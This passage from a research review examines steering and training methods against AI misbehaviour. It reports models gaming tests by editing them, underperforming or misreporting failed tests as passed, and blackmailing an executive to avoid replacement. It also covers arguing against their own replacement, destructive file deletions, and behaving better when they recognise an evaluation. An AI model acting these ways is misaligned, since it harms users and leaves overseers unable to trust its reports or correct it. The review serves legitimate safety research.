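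A developer may not need either method if stopping training earlier is enough. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had learned an average of 93% of the task, and at least 90% in five of the seven. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

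Early stopping did much worse on bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and no model could learn 90% of the task without it. Early stopping also needs a test that detects the misalignment, so it can't help with a problem that appears only after deployment. CAFT and preventative steering don't need such a test, but the developer has to know which trait to target.

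## What is lost when the removed state carries information the model needs?

An internal state that pushes a model towards bad behavior can also carry true information. In the earlier coding agent example, deleting the pressure signal stopped the agent from cheating, but also from reporting that the task was failing. A real model would lose information this way only if its honest behavior depended on the deleted direction and it had no other usable source of that information.

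These states often activate in response to real problems. In transcripts from the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the "panicked" vector activated when the model searched for a user account that did not exist, and the "frustrated" vector when an interface did not respond as expected. The "angry" vector activated while the model refused to help design features meant to addict children.

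### A direction for tasks that are going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction for this kind of trouble without using examples of cheating. Three models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, wrote short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories the work advanced, and in others each fix failed or broke something else. The researchers told the models not to use emotional words or state how the task was going. They then took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story and removed from it the main directions of variation in neutral conversations. They call the result "task badness".

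To check what the direction tracks, researchers gave the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but did not rise as much with the number of seconds.

The next experiment tracked task badness during attempts at a programming task whose tests contradicted each other. The right response is to report the conflict, and editing the tests counts as cheating. In Qwen, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's size over the ten turns before the first test edit, but rose by only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. In the runs with cheating, it peaked at 6.5% just after the first edit and fell to 0.8% by the end, near its level on a solvable version of the task. In the runs without cheating, it ended at 5.6%.

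So the signal seems to track whether the model has found a way to finish, including by cheating. Its absolute level also predicted cheating poorly, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A cap at a fixed level, like the one Meek and colleagues used against reward hacking, would therefore affect many honest runs too.

### What stronger subtraction removed

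The researchers next subtracted the direction from Qwen's activations while it worked on one of these tasks. Each amount is a share of the residual stream's size, and the last column covers only runs without cheating:

| Amount subtracted | Runs that cheat | Replies to a rejection that point out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| 0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
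| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At steering strengths up to 0.25, the model still recognized that no solution could satisfy the tests. Steering mainly changed how long it kept trying. In runs where it never cheated, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When it did cheat, it started later, at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45.

At 0.5, the model wrote in 13 of 20 runs that a test had passed, directly after a message that the test had failed. In one reply, it took the letter F, which marks a failed test, as confirmation of a pass. A model that treats its tests as passed has no reason to cheat, so the 0% cheating rate in the table isn't a gain in honesty. None of the tested amounts ended the cheating without impairing the model's recognition of failed tests.

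Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. At 0.5, Qwen's scores fell by 5.8 points on school math problems and 3.7 points on a broad knowledge test, which suggests mild general damage. Qwen also solved the solvable version of the task in all 20 runs. On that version, the belief that the tests have passed is correct, so only a task that the model is failing can expose the error.

The effect was partly specific to task badness. Subtracting 0.25 of the desperation direction lowered cheating to 64%, and a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%. A random direction had no effect, but a nostalgia direction, which has no obvious connection to cheating, lowered it to 83%. Adding task badness also raised cheating on a second task from 41% to 87%. These doses are much larger than any natural change, and task badness rose before a cheat by only about a tenth of the 0.25 dose.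 Ordinary changes in task badness therefore probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

Results were weaker in the other two models. In GPT-OSS, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. The researchers steered this model on a solvable problem where it could cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise cheating. One of two random directions lowered cheating further, to 1 of 146 runs, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. So the GPT-OSS result doesn't show that task badness in particular drives cheating.

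In Gemma, subtraction lowered cheating from 42% to 20% on a task with contradictory tests, addition raised it to 56%, and a random direction made no significant difference. Steering had no effect on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions did not clearly forbid copying, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness causes only the cheating that a model recognizes as cheating. Their evidence that subtraction hides failure comes from one task in Qwen, so it shows that the loss can happen but not how common it is.

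### Can a developer remove the mood and keep the information?

If the direction mixes an emotional tone with facts about the task, subtracting only the tone might be enough. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into two perpendicular parts. The mood part is a blend of 53 emotion directions, closest to desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. The task part is everything left over, and it overlaps considerably with a separate direction for impossible tasks. The two parts account for 34% and 66% of the squared length, so if $m$ and $t$ are versions of them with length 1,

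$$v = \sqrt{0.34}\,m + \sqrt{0.66}\,t \approx 0.58\,m + 0.81\,t$$

Subtracting 0.25 of $m$, the smaller, emotional part, lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting 0.25 of $t$ lowered it only to 70%. This favors removing the mood alone. However, the researchers report that strongly subtracting desperation also disrupted Qwen's recognition of failure. The mood part may carry some of the information itself, or later layers may use the two parts together.

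*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that a model's emotional states would be hard to separate from the information they carry. Emotion vectors may capture part of how the model represents its situation, including how few options remain and how likely it is that someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation. On this account, the desperation vector becomes less active when a model finds a way to cheat because the model now represents itself as having a way forward.

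Peiris describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, working on a statement it could not prove. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that this is odd if the vectors track emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But a person can also feel satisfied with a wrong proof, so the episode fits the view that the vectors track emotions as well as it fits Peiris's account.

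If Peiris is right, subtracting an emotion vector may change the tone of the model's writing but leave much of what drives its behavior in place. Removal would then take less information from the model but also give the developer less protection. The strong effect of the mood part in Qwen counts against this, at least for cheating on impossible tasks. Peiris proposes reading emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features on the same episodes, including ones where a model hid its rule-breaking. If only the autoencoder features responded in those cases, monitoring emotion vectors would miss that kind of misconduct.

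### When calm makes behavior worse

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors has large effects on its misconduct. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model acts as a company's email assistant, learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the desperation vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount of the calm vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting desperation or adding calm lowered it to 0%.

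The researchers also steered the model on seven impossible coding tasks. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the desperation vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. The calm vector had the opposite effect, and the model cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it. These figures measure only misconduct, so they don't show whether a calmed model still recognized the threat or the impossible test as clearly as before.

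Other emotions are hard to sort into helpful and harmful ones. Adding either happiness or sadness lowered the rate of blackmail. Subtracting nervousness raised it, and the model then reasoned confidently, with few moral reservations. Nervousness may therefore have contributed to its restraint.

In ordinary conversation too, steering towards happy, loving or calm made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, when one user said that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions. With the loving vector added, it encouraged the belief, and with the calm vector subtracted, it told the user they were having a mental breakdown. Anthropic suggests aiming for the honesty and warmth of a trusted adviser, or finding a way to separate sycophancy from emotion.

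A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, found that calm can also make an agent more reckless. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and had an earlier version of the model continue while they steered it with emotion representations. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, too, positive emotion was higher and negative emotion lower just before destructive actions.

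Desperation and frustration are both negative emotions, but desperation encouraged cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while frustration discouraged destructive actions in Mythos Preview. A developer who subtracted negative emotion in general could reduce one kind of misconduct and increase another.

The system card also describes a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys it was not supposed to have. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced the searching, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in this case the model never considered it and worked on the task by ordinary means. Anthropic believes the feature encodes both the forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. Suppression worked well in that session,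 but the model gave no warning of the kind a user may need.

### Does training hide the state instead?

Developers could instead train a model not to express distress. Anthropic worries that the model would learn to mask the state, and that this habit might spread to other forms of secrecy or dishonesty, much as training on narrow bad data can cause emergent misalignment.

This is a hypothesis, and the emotion study did not train any model to test it. The study's closest evidence is that a model steered towards desperation wrote composed reasoning. This shows that a state can affect behavior without appearing in the text, but not that training would cause this.

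Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, had tested part of the idea a month earlier. They gave Gemma 3 27B tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected its answers over several turns. Its replies often expressed despair, ranging from deep apologies to incoherent breakdowns. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make calm responses more likely than frustrated ones, training on 280 pairs in which both responses answered the same puzzle. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the change carried over to other kinds of question.

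Two checks tested whether the training had only hidden the frustration. First, training the layers from 40 onward did not work, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training them all. If the training had changed only the final wording, the later layers should have been enough. Second, estimates of emotion from the middle layers were lower in the trained model than in the original, even when both processed the same highly frustrated text. In this model, the training seems to have weakened the state itself.

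*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also tests the same model's behavior. Rejecting the model's answers, without steering, made it more frustrated and raised the rate at which it read an answer key by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions lowered both its frustration and its rule-breaking, even when the original and fine-tuned models received identical conversation histories. A model that had only learned to hide its frustration would presumably have kept breaking the rules. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

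Both studies are evidence against the hypothesis for Gemma, but Gemma may be too weak a model to test it properly. Soligo and colleagues suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it cannot manage its output strategically while in a strong internal state, and they warn that more capable models might learn to do so. Neither study tested whether training of this kind makes a model more secretive in general.

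### Training good conduct under pressure

The alternative is to leave the pressure state in place and train the model to respond to it honestly. If this works, it preserves the model's knowledge that a task is failing, the deliberation that frustration can prompt, and a signal that developers can monitor. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe the goal as models that notice failure without the pressure that comes with it.

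The Gemma experiments are only indirect evidence for this approach, because both weakened the state. When Soligo and colleagues had the DPO-trained model continue replies that were already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. They describe the training as preventing spirals of frustration but not enabling recovery from them. Their capability tests covered math, science and general reasoning, but did not measure whether a calmer model still detects its own failures.

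Some current models already behave well under pressure. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. In some runs, they added a history of criticized failures or a threat of shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the contradiction in 238. The other three models cheated in 65% to 86% of their runs.

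Training under pressure would aim for this conduct, in which the model recognizes the failure and reports it rather than covering it up. But Ozer and Nti did not measure internal states or identify what made the two Claude models different. Their training may have made them respond well to pressure, or the prompts may never have put them in such a state. *Teaching Claude Why* also leaves this question open.

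Pressure may also explain only part of the cheating. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, but the shutdown threat had no effect. The planned analysis combined the two kinds of pressure, and their combined effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a later condition with seven models, adding one sentence that told the model to follow the specification and explain any conflict eliminated cheating across all 280 runs. Unclear priorities, which are much easier to fix, may therefore have mattered as much as pressure.

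The study also shows that keeping the information isn't enough. Ozer and Nti later added two more models, and both cheated, bringing the number that did to five. The models' reasoning showed that they recognized the contradiction in 97% of the cheating runs, but they explained it clearly in the final report in only 30%. Training would have to get the model to tell the user what it recognizes.

No one seems to have trained a model to act well while a pressure direction stays switched on, and then tested both its conduct and its awareness of failure. Results from latent adversarial training support the general method, but mainly for refusals, where the model doesn't need to judge how its own work is going.

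Such training could also lose information if a developer applied it carelessly. Suppose half of all tasks are failing, and the pressure state is strong in 80% of those and 10% of the others. A strong state then means that the task is failing with probability

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1} \approx 89\%$$

Now suppose the developer switches the state on in a random half of all training runs. It is then strong in 90% of the failing tasks and 55% of the others, and the probability drops to

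$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.55} \approx 62\%$$

A model trained on these runs would probably learn to rely less on the state when judging its progress. It might end up like the Qwen model under strong subtraction, with the signal present but unused. Switching the state on only in tasks the model really is failing would avoid this, and tasks with contradictory tests are easy to produce. The training would also have to reward accurate reports of the failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if cheating both relieves the pressure and earns a reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen the link from pressure to cheating.

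Jhaveri and colleagues point out that evaluations that always start with a fresh conversation cover only one of the states a model can be in, and they recommend first giving the model a history of successes and failures. For a model trained this way, a useful test would begin after many failed attempts and score both whether the model cheats and whether it correctly reports that the task has failed.

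## Should a model's awareness of being tested be suppressed?

A model's awareness that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is usually accurate, so suppressing it misleads the model about its situation. The same is true of the pressure state that arises when a model is failing a task. But pressure tends to make models cheat, while evaluation awareness often makes them behave better. Developers who suppress evaluation awareness mostly want to measure how the model behaves without it, and they expect the model to behave worse.

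### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception.

The simplest check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who looked only at spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness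 had fallen.

Open models show a similar gap. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six of them in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, at the best layer, the projection onto this direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Random directions did not do this. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and a prompt's projection barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

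Donnelly and colleagues looked for a more reliable way to detect unspoken awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. A developer who suppresses awareness therefore has no dependable way to check that it is gone.

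### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes the best-known attempt at suppression. One set of 100 test scenarios gave the model an opportunity to misbehave in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

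The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness and steered against each of them at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real scenario. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its conduct depended on the direction and on the test:

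| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files that it normally refused to delete. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested may have influenced the refusal without appearing in the text.

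Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. That version reacted more strongly to steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness and some from better behavior that doesn't depend on it.

Suppression also increased misbehavior in longer audits, where another AI system plays the user and the environment. In one audit, the model managed a mine that was contaminating the water of nearby villages. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximizing production and described the health effects as a manageable tradeoff. Across the audits, the added misbehavior was mostly passive compliance with harmful instructions, and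 the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Researchers disagree about how the awareness affected the model's behavior. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The steering experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict worse behavior when awareness is suppressed.

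### What a change under steering shows

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_A$ when it recognizes a test and at rate $m_U$ when it doesn't. If steering removes a share $k$ of the awareness and adds a side effect $s$, the observed rate is roughly

$$m = (1-k)\,m_A + k\,m_U + s$$

For Sonnet 4.5 on the first test, $m_A$ is 0 and the highest $m$ is about 8%. If steering removed half the awareness and had no side effects, the unaware model would misbehave about 16% of the time. If steering removed all the awareness but its side effects caused all of the misbehavior, the unaware model would never misbehave. So the rate at which the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real could be higher or lower than 8%.

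Steering may cause general damage as a side effect. When the steered model deleted the files, it wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves in such scenarios without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

To test for general damage, Anthropic steered against ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. Mentions of tests fell less, and the model took no misaligned actions, so a push of that size isn't enough by itself to cause such actions. But the researchers matched the strength only to the other autoencoder features. The directions from prompt pairs varied in size, and Google DeepMind describes one of them as the most effective.

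An evaluation-awareness vector can also carry a second concept. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the vector contains something related to misalignment, which would produce misbehavior directly, but its researchers doubt that this happened with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also considers it unlikely, because the prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad behavior, but cannot rule it out.

Random features are a poor check for this problem, since they are unlikely to involve ethics or suspicion. The "fake or suspicious content" feature is the most doubtful case. A model probably uses such a feature to notice fraud in ordinary work, so suppressing it could make the model more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests.

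In the financial crimes test, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested, and suppression never led to misconduct. This is partial evidence that the vectors don't cause misconduct directly. If they did, some would probably have appeared in this test too, unless the scenarios were less tempting.

Anthropic also has some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. It collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the natural activation of four of the features was slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. This suggests that awareness restrains the model, but only weakly.

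Similar doubts apply to steering experiments in general. *SteerCheck* (2026) studies which controls researchers need before they can attribute a change in behavior to the concept a vector is named after. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns that a vector that works on some inputs may fail or even reverse on others. It also links steering itself to broad misbehavior, which a developer might mistake for conduct the model had been hiding.

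Hua and colleagues avoided part of this ambiguity in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by building a model with a known response to tests. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model learned to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) to Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behavior.

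Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that actually encoded misalignment would remove them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steering can make a model act as if it were deployed. However, the researchers trained the model to associate tests with type hints, and associations that form naturally may be harder to suppress.

### When suppression changes little

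If a model behaves the same after suppression, it may be well behaved in both conditions, or the steering may not have removed any awareness. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave models performance figures for two AI systems and asked whether the newer one should replace the older one. Each model answered twice, once as the older system and once as the newer one. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model argued against replacement as the older system but for it as the newer one, despite identical figures.

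The researchers then steered two models away from evaluation awareness and towards it:

| Self-preservation rate | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Migliarini and colleagues see no evidence that awareness of the test was hiding a stronger tendency towards self-preservation. This seems right for Nemotron, but perhaps only because there was little awareness to suppress. Phrases about being in a test appeared in 0.8% of its outputs without steering and 0.7% with suppression. Inducing awareness raised this to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation rate by 16.8 percentage points. So Nemotron's behavior probably depends on whether it recognizes a test, even though suppression had no effect.

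There was no random-vector control for these figures, and the measure is sensitive to general damage. A model that answered at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25%, so steering that merely made the answers less coherent would lower a high rate. To bring Nemotron's rate down to 39.9% in this way, it would have to randomize about 53% of the cases:

$$\frac{56.7 - 39.9}{56.7 - 25} \approx 0.53$$

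Damage on that scale would probably be noticeable, so an effect of awareness is more likely. Qwen's results are harder to interpret. Its rate fell to near the random level under both kinds of steering, but its unsteered rate already varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points.

The researchers also told Qwen models in the prompt that they were being evaluated. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the thinking model but rose from 76.6% to 78.7% in the version without extended reasoning. A model may need to do some reasoning before its awareness affects a decision.

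Awareness could make a model look worse. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that some apparent scheming is an attempt to give AI researchers the interesting results they seem to want. If so, suppressing awareness could reduce measured misconduct without making the model any safer in ordinary use. When the team steered a model with features related to sycophancy and features related to scheming, they could not tell which explained its behavior. Other research that Donnelly and colleagues review found that the effects of steering awareness differ in size and direction between models.

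Awareness of being tested may have only a limited effect on how some current models behave. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

### Training for the same conduct either way

Keeping awareness suppressed after release would make little sense for a model like Sonnet 4.5, because it would remove a belief that seems to restrain the model and perhaps some of its ability to notice suspicious content. A better goal is a model that behaves equally well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In the formula above, $m_A$ and $m_U$ would then be equally low, and the amount of awareness removed by steering would no longer matter.

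OpenAI and Apollo Research tried something similar with the anti-scheming training described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, and require the model to follow this rule even in unfamiliar situations. Across more than 180 test environments unlike those in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

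But the training also made the models more aware of tests. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about evaluation made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests and might not carry over to ordinary use.

Deception fell less in a test based on conversations that resemble real use, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says the two results are not directly comparable and that it does not fully understand why they differ, but it names awareness of being tested as one possible cause. This awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities, so avoiding anti-scheming training wouldn't solve the problem.

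A more direct approach would adapt consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues used against sycophancy and jailbreaks. A developer could record a model's good answers in scenarios that it recognizes as tests, then train it to give the same answers while steering suppresses that recognition. Telling the model that it is deployed may not be enough to suppress the recognition. When Baek and colleagues did this, models still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations, depending on the model and the writing style.

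After this kind of training, the vector would no longer be a reliable measuring tool, because the model might learn to behave well only when that vector is applied. The developer would need to test the model with directions not used in training, and in scenarios the model does not recognize as tests.

More realistic scenarios avoid the side effects of steering. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could not reliably distinguish the simulations from real sessions, and the best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell that something was different. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested.

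Souly and colleagues point out that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because high-stakes tasks are rare in real use and a model can reasonably guess that such a task is a test. If a real task would arouse the same suspicion, the test still predicts what the model would do. Suppressing the suspicion would then make the test less realistic, because the model would seldom be so unsuspecting during a real task.

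## What does each approach cost in capability and side effects?

Changing a model to fix one behavior can have four drawbacks. The model may lose general ability, such as knowledge or coding skill. It may lose knowledge or good behavior closely related to the target, such as knowledge of ordinary virology when a developer removes knowledge of hazardous biology. It may start refusing harmless requests. The change also takes computation, either once in training or every time the model runs.

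### What a stable exam score can hide

Most papers measure cost with MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, which mainly captures general ability. It covers 57 subjects. If they all counted equally and a model fell from 70% to guessing (25%) in one of them, the average would drop by only

$$\frac{70 - 25}{57} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

MMLU also doesn't test whether a model refuses the right requests, and a model can pick an option without being able to write a coherent answer. In an extreme example from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), a Llama model that had unlearned biology still scored 60.7% on one section of MMLU, down from 64.1%, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 13.6 to 2,870. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this model had become very bad at predicting normal text.

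An ordinary safety test can miss damage too. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four small models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They used five methods, and set up each one to preserve refusals of harmful requests. These are the average changes over the 20 combinations of model and method:

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered (two benchmarks) | +14 and +21 points |
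| MMLU | −3 points |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | −1 point |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | −16 points |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. Nearly half of the average MMLU loss came from a single combination that badly damaged the model. A developer who checked only MMLU and plain harmful requests would have approved most of the other 19.

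### Side effects of steering on safety

Since Goyal and Daumé were steering against a kind of refusal, it isn't surprising that they weakened refusal elsewhere. Steering can also affect behaviors that seem unrelated to its target. Siu and colleagues measured this on 17 datasets with a score they call entanglement. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it, then over the $n$ datasets that steering did not target,

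$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Changes of 2, −2 and 10 points give an entanglement score of 6. Improvements raise the score as much as declines of the same size, so a high score means steering was imprecise, but not necessarily that it made the model worse.

Steering made some social behaviors worse by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. It could also make the Llama model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even when applied only to prompts that resembled the target. This conditional steering usually gave a better tradeoff than steering on every prompt, but it worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias prompts look like ordinary ones. Some of the side effects come from experiments that steered models towards harmful answers, as an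 attacker would.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested how steering affects jailbreaks in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models along directions for traits such as openness and self-awareness. Steering usually changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple template-based jailbreaks, increases often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

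A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder. A steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. For one kind of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line had a slope of about −125, so a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would add about 12.5 percentage points to the attack's success rate per unit of steering strength, compared with a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction.

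The same overlap caused over-refusal when a steering vector pointed towards refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors reduced their effect on jailbreaks by only 11% to 25% on average, which suggests the vectors also affected safety in ways the single refusal direction doesn't capture.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, replied five months later that developers can avoid most of this cost. Instead of assuming that the refusal direction is the right one to remove, they learn which direction to ablate from the steering vector. The training chooses this direction to restore refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the steering effect may change and how often the model may refuse harmless requests. These are the average attack success rates over three traits and seven kinds of test:

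| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that were absent from training. It barely changed over-refusal on ordinary instructions, and on borderline ones it raised it by at most about 4 points compared with ordinary steering.

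The two Qwen models became safer than they were without steering because the training also rewards extra refusals. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. The harmful part of a vector can therefore be removed, but finding it takes a careful search and suitable test prompts.

The table covers steering towards a trait, whereas removal usually means steering away from one. For the same three traits and seven tests, steering away at equal strength lowered the average attack success rate by about 8 and 5 points in the two Qwen models and raised it by about 3 in Llama. So subtracting a trait may harm safety less than adding one, but three traits are too few to be sure.

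The risk also depends on where the vector comes from. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, adding a vector derived from fine-tuning on insecure code made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, while the unsteered model almost never did. No developer would add this vector deliberately, but the result shows how broadly a vector from one narrow task can affect a model's behavior.

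### Capping or uniform subtraction?

Because capping leaves ordinary tokens unchanged, it should have fewer side effects than uniform subtraction. Meek and colleagues tested both on Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent, in runs of up to 120 turns. They used 30 problems, each with corrupted tests that an honest solution could not pass and with the original tests. The model attempted each version twice:

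| Intervention | Hacks the corrupted tests | Submits an honest solution to them | Solves the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Subtract 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Subtract 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Add an optimized vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

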